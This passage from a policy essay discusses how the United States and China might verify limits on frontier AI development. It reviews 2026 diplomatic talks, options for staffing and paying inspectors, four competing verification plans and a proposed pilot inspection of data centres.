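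Daley's point about a lead that might become a lasting monopoly leads to the same conclusion. He adds that mutual warning is more plausible if both countries dread the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of its plan. It argues that this loss is acceptable because the race could cause human extinction. In the example, that view would mean a risk of disaster much higher than 20%.

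A leader can still gain from inspection because it may not know how close the follower is, particularly if the follower is secretive. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials valued talks on AI safety because the talks could reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a reason for Washington to talk, but Chinese officials who read Chow's account would probably become more careful about what they say.

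### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have begun with talks, a much smaller step than inspection. They agreed to a new round on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats that omission as significant.

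On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" but presented the proposal as a channel for communication, not a treaty. American negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, although China has consistently wanted to reopen them. They may therefore have held back the concession most likely to persuade China to accept something more intrusive.

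Six days later the two sides announced they had agreed on such a channel. Experts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions inspection. On 11 November Bessent said he hoped to discuss the alert channel and model-testing standards with Chinese officials at a meeting in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

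Incident alerts depend on the host to report its own failures, so they give a rival little assurance that the host has no secret project. A shared testing standard would help future inspectors more, because two governments that cannot agree on what a test shows will also disagree about what an inspector finds.

China does not appear to have said publicly whether it would host foreign AI inspectors. Its official statements have favoured a larger role for the United Nations in governing AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, identifies this as a point of disagreement with Washington. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The Trump administration has since become keener on AI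 safety, but it has not publicly withdrawn that position. China's record on inspection is mixed. It regularly hosts OPCW inspectors, but it has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996. The United States has also signed but not ratified the treaty.

American companies have moved further than either government. In the statement of 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked for help developing tools to pace AI development. Industry's consent matters for inspections. The chemical treaty was easier to carry out because industry wanted it, whereas talks on inspections for biological weapons failed partly over commercial secrets. amodo presents the request as support for verification technology that would let the United States and China slow down without naive trust. But asking for help to develop tools does not commit the signatories'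 employers to admitting Chinese officials.

In June 2026 an American order restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. A government that worries about foreigners using a model will be very reluctant to let a rival's inspectors read the code behind it. Inspectors who only count chips would be easier to reconcile with such an order, because they would not need to use the model.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would mainly work on its own systems. This avoids nearly every drawback of hosting, but each side would have little evidence of what the other had done.

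### Whose inspectors?

If the two governments agreed on inspection, they would have to decide who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database covering 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| Type of treaty | Who usually inspects |
|---|---|
| Bilateral | The parties' own inspectors, 95% of the time; an institution's, 4.9% |
| Multilateral | An institution's inspectors, 47.4% of the time |

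The percentages seem to be based on the database's 99 verification mechanisms, not its 33 treaties, because they match 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. A treaty with many kinds of inspection therefore counts for more than a treaty with one. Most of the bilateral cases are between Washington and Moscow, so the figures reflect those two governments' preferences more than any general rule.

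The pattern makes practical sense. Two countries need only two teams, but if 50 countries inspected one another, each would have to host 49. An institution needs only one inspectorate, and its findings are harder for a government to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. For an agreement between the United States and China alone, past practice supports using the parties' own inspectors, as at Votkinsk. But other countries also have large data centres, so a two-country agreement would leave room for evasion, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient.

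A mixed arrangement might suit both governments better than either model. Daley imagines a technical secretariat that the two countries govern together. It would receive narrowly defined reports on how companies use their chips, compare them with inventories and ask for managed access when the two did not match. The secretariat could later admit other members, and Washington would not have to accept a UN agency.

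The database also shows that governments have usually used bilateral treaties to promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten such clauses are bilateral, as are all seven bans on concealment. That count looks incomplete, since the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original parties, contains both kinds of clause. Their recommendation is still sensible, because a host would give up very little by promising not to hide data centres from satellites, and the promise would help with the sites that inspectors can't visit.

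#### Pay and recruitment

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn at most $130,000. An AI inspector who became good at the job would soon have several tempting offers from private employers, including companies the inspector had just visited. Chemical and nuclear inspectors get fewer such offers.

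The total cost would be manageable. To keep two people at a site at all hours takes about ten inspectors, if each works 1,700 hours a year:

2 × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,700 hours ≈ 10

Thirty sites would need about 300 people, slightly more than the IAEA's core of travelling inspectors. Paying them would cost $30 million a year at $100,000 each, or $300 million at $1 million each. Even the larger sum is much less than the price of one large data centre. The difficulty is that an international agency would have to pay its inspectors several times as much as its director.

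The inspectorate could avoid most of this by hiring different people for different tasks. Careful technicians can check serial numbers, seals and cables, and a contractor supplied most of the Americans at Votkinsk. Only the few people who read training logs would need an AI engineer's knowledge. Governments and companies could also lend experts for a year or two, but then the inspectorate would depend on people with a second employer, the arrangement that ruined UNSCOM's reputation in Iraq.

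The inspectors would also have to relearn their work often, because AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely apply. The rules would always be out of date if every change had to go back to the Senate. But if a technical body could change them alone, senators would be voting for an agreement without knowing what it would later require.

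### Four plans and their price

The proposals differ mainly in how much a host would have to accept at first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with remote monitoring, in which a new organisation would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Its inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member requested a visit.

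With the plan's automatic triggers for challenge inspections, governments would argue about how sensitive to make the triggers instead of about whom to accuse. Suppose the network watches 300 data centres and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any month:

300 × 0.02 × 12 = 72 needless inspections a year

This is four times as many inspections as New START allowed. Hosts would press for a less sensitive trigger, and suspicious governments for a more sensitive one, much as in 1963. The plan came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and leaves most such details open.

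The draft treaty on superintelligence, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would require much more. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips until engineers had developed reliable on-chip monitoring. Investigators would check compliance with the ban on research through interviews and whistleblowers. The draft also gives special weight to the independent findings of American and Chinese agencies, so neither government would have to rely on an international staff.

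The agreement would give strong assurance about large training runs at declared sites, but countries would have to give up new training above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and describe stages that would lead up to the full agreement. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join.

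The best-known plan is an "IAEA for AI". OpenAI's leaders proposed a version in May 2023, in which an international authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects. They suggested reaching it in phases, with companies first adopting some of its rules voluntarily and individual countries then making them law. The first phase has arguably begun with embedded evaluators and the White House accord, and the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would belong to the second.

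A phased plan is politically attractive because each step has some value even if the next never comes. But the early steps mainly reassure the host's own public, and a rival would learn little until the last one. The IAEA took a long time to develop the inspection role its admirers have in mind. It began work in 1957, but its board approved the standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material only in 1971, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty had created the obligation to accept such inspections.

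In a paper the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues ask how governments can turn a promise into a concrete claim that someone could check, but they do not design an institution. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which presumably correspond to people examining a company, technical evidence about a computation, and monitoring built into chips and data centres. Governments could combine these approaches and choose the least revealing one that settles a given claim. Because Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, it is a more promising basis for talks than a plan from one side, although it doesn't represent either government's position.

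The table compares these plans with Whole-Lab Inspection, which asks the most of a host. The judgements are rough.

| Plan | Access | Assurance for a rival | Exposure of the host | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Remote data, with visits to large or suspicious sites | Fair for large declared sites | Low to moderate | Needs a new organisation and agreed triggers |
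| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | Continuing access to chips, interviews with researchers | High for training runs, lower for research | High | Some tools exist, political support does not |
| Phased "IAEA for AI" | Companies first, then national regulators, then an agency | Low until the last phase | Low at first | First phase under way |
| Shih and colleagues | Whatever the claim requires | Depends on the claim | Adjustable | Needs research and testing |
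| Whole-Lab Inspection | Offices, data centres, messages and code | High, including for some research | Very high | Companies have tried parts of it with private evaluators |

Governments seem most likely to accept inspections of chips and electricity at commercial data centres that each side has declared. The country ahead in AI would prefer this form because it would reveal few of that country's research methods. A licensing law could make such inspections legal in the United States, and technicians could do most of the work. The country behind might ask for something in return, most obviously looser chip export controls, which the US government has so far refused to discuss.

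### What a first trial could be

Governments have tested inspection methods before agreeing to rely on them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to place a cable in the ground near the bomb, and the Soviet side preferred seismic readings. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tried both methods, measuring a nuclear explosion at each other's test site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. The two governments signed a verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

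Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment as an example of rivals working together on verification, which they consider one of the safer subjects for joint AI research. Daley prefers another precedent, an international group of scientists that developed and tested methods for a complete test ban before governments agreed on one. Its work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI, so he suggests short cycles that could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

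An AI trial could use one ordinary data centre in each country, with perhaps 10,000 older chips, no frontier models and an owner who volunteers. The owner's consent would make a warrant unnecessary, and older chips would reduce the worry about secrets. Each host would hand over an inventory, then have a team try to cheat by replacing 1% of the chips, carrying some out past the guards and running undeclared jobs. The visitors would have two weeks to find what they could with random checks, seals, cameras and power meters. The host's experts would then examine the visitors' notes and instruments and report what a spy could have learned from them.

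Such a trial would replace some guesses with rough measurements. If inspectors found 18 of 20 hidden alterations, their true success rate could be between about 68% and 99%. Daley wants testers to publish such ranges, agree beforehand on what a cheat might try, disclose who paid for the work and let others repeat it. He would keep the most sensitive methods secret so that the results don't show cheats how to evade inspection.

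Once both sides had shown that they could guard a building together, they could move on to the mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. A trial of inspections inside companies would be harder to arrange. The United States and China could instead each have a domestic team play the foreign inspectors at one of their own companies, as Britain did at its military sites before the chemical weapons treaty. The two governments could then share what they learned about procedure, but not what the teams had read.
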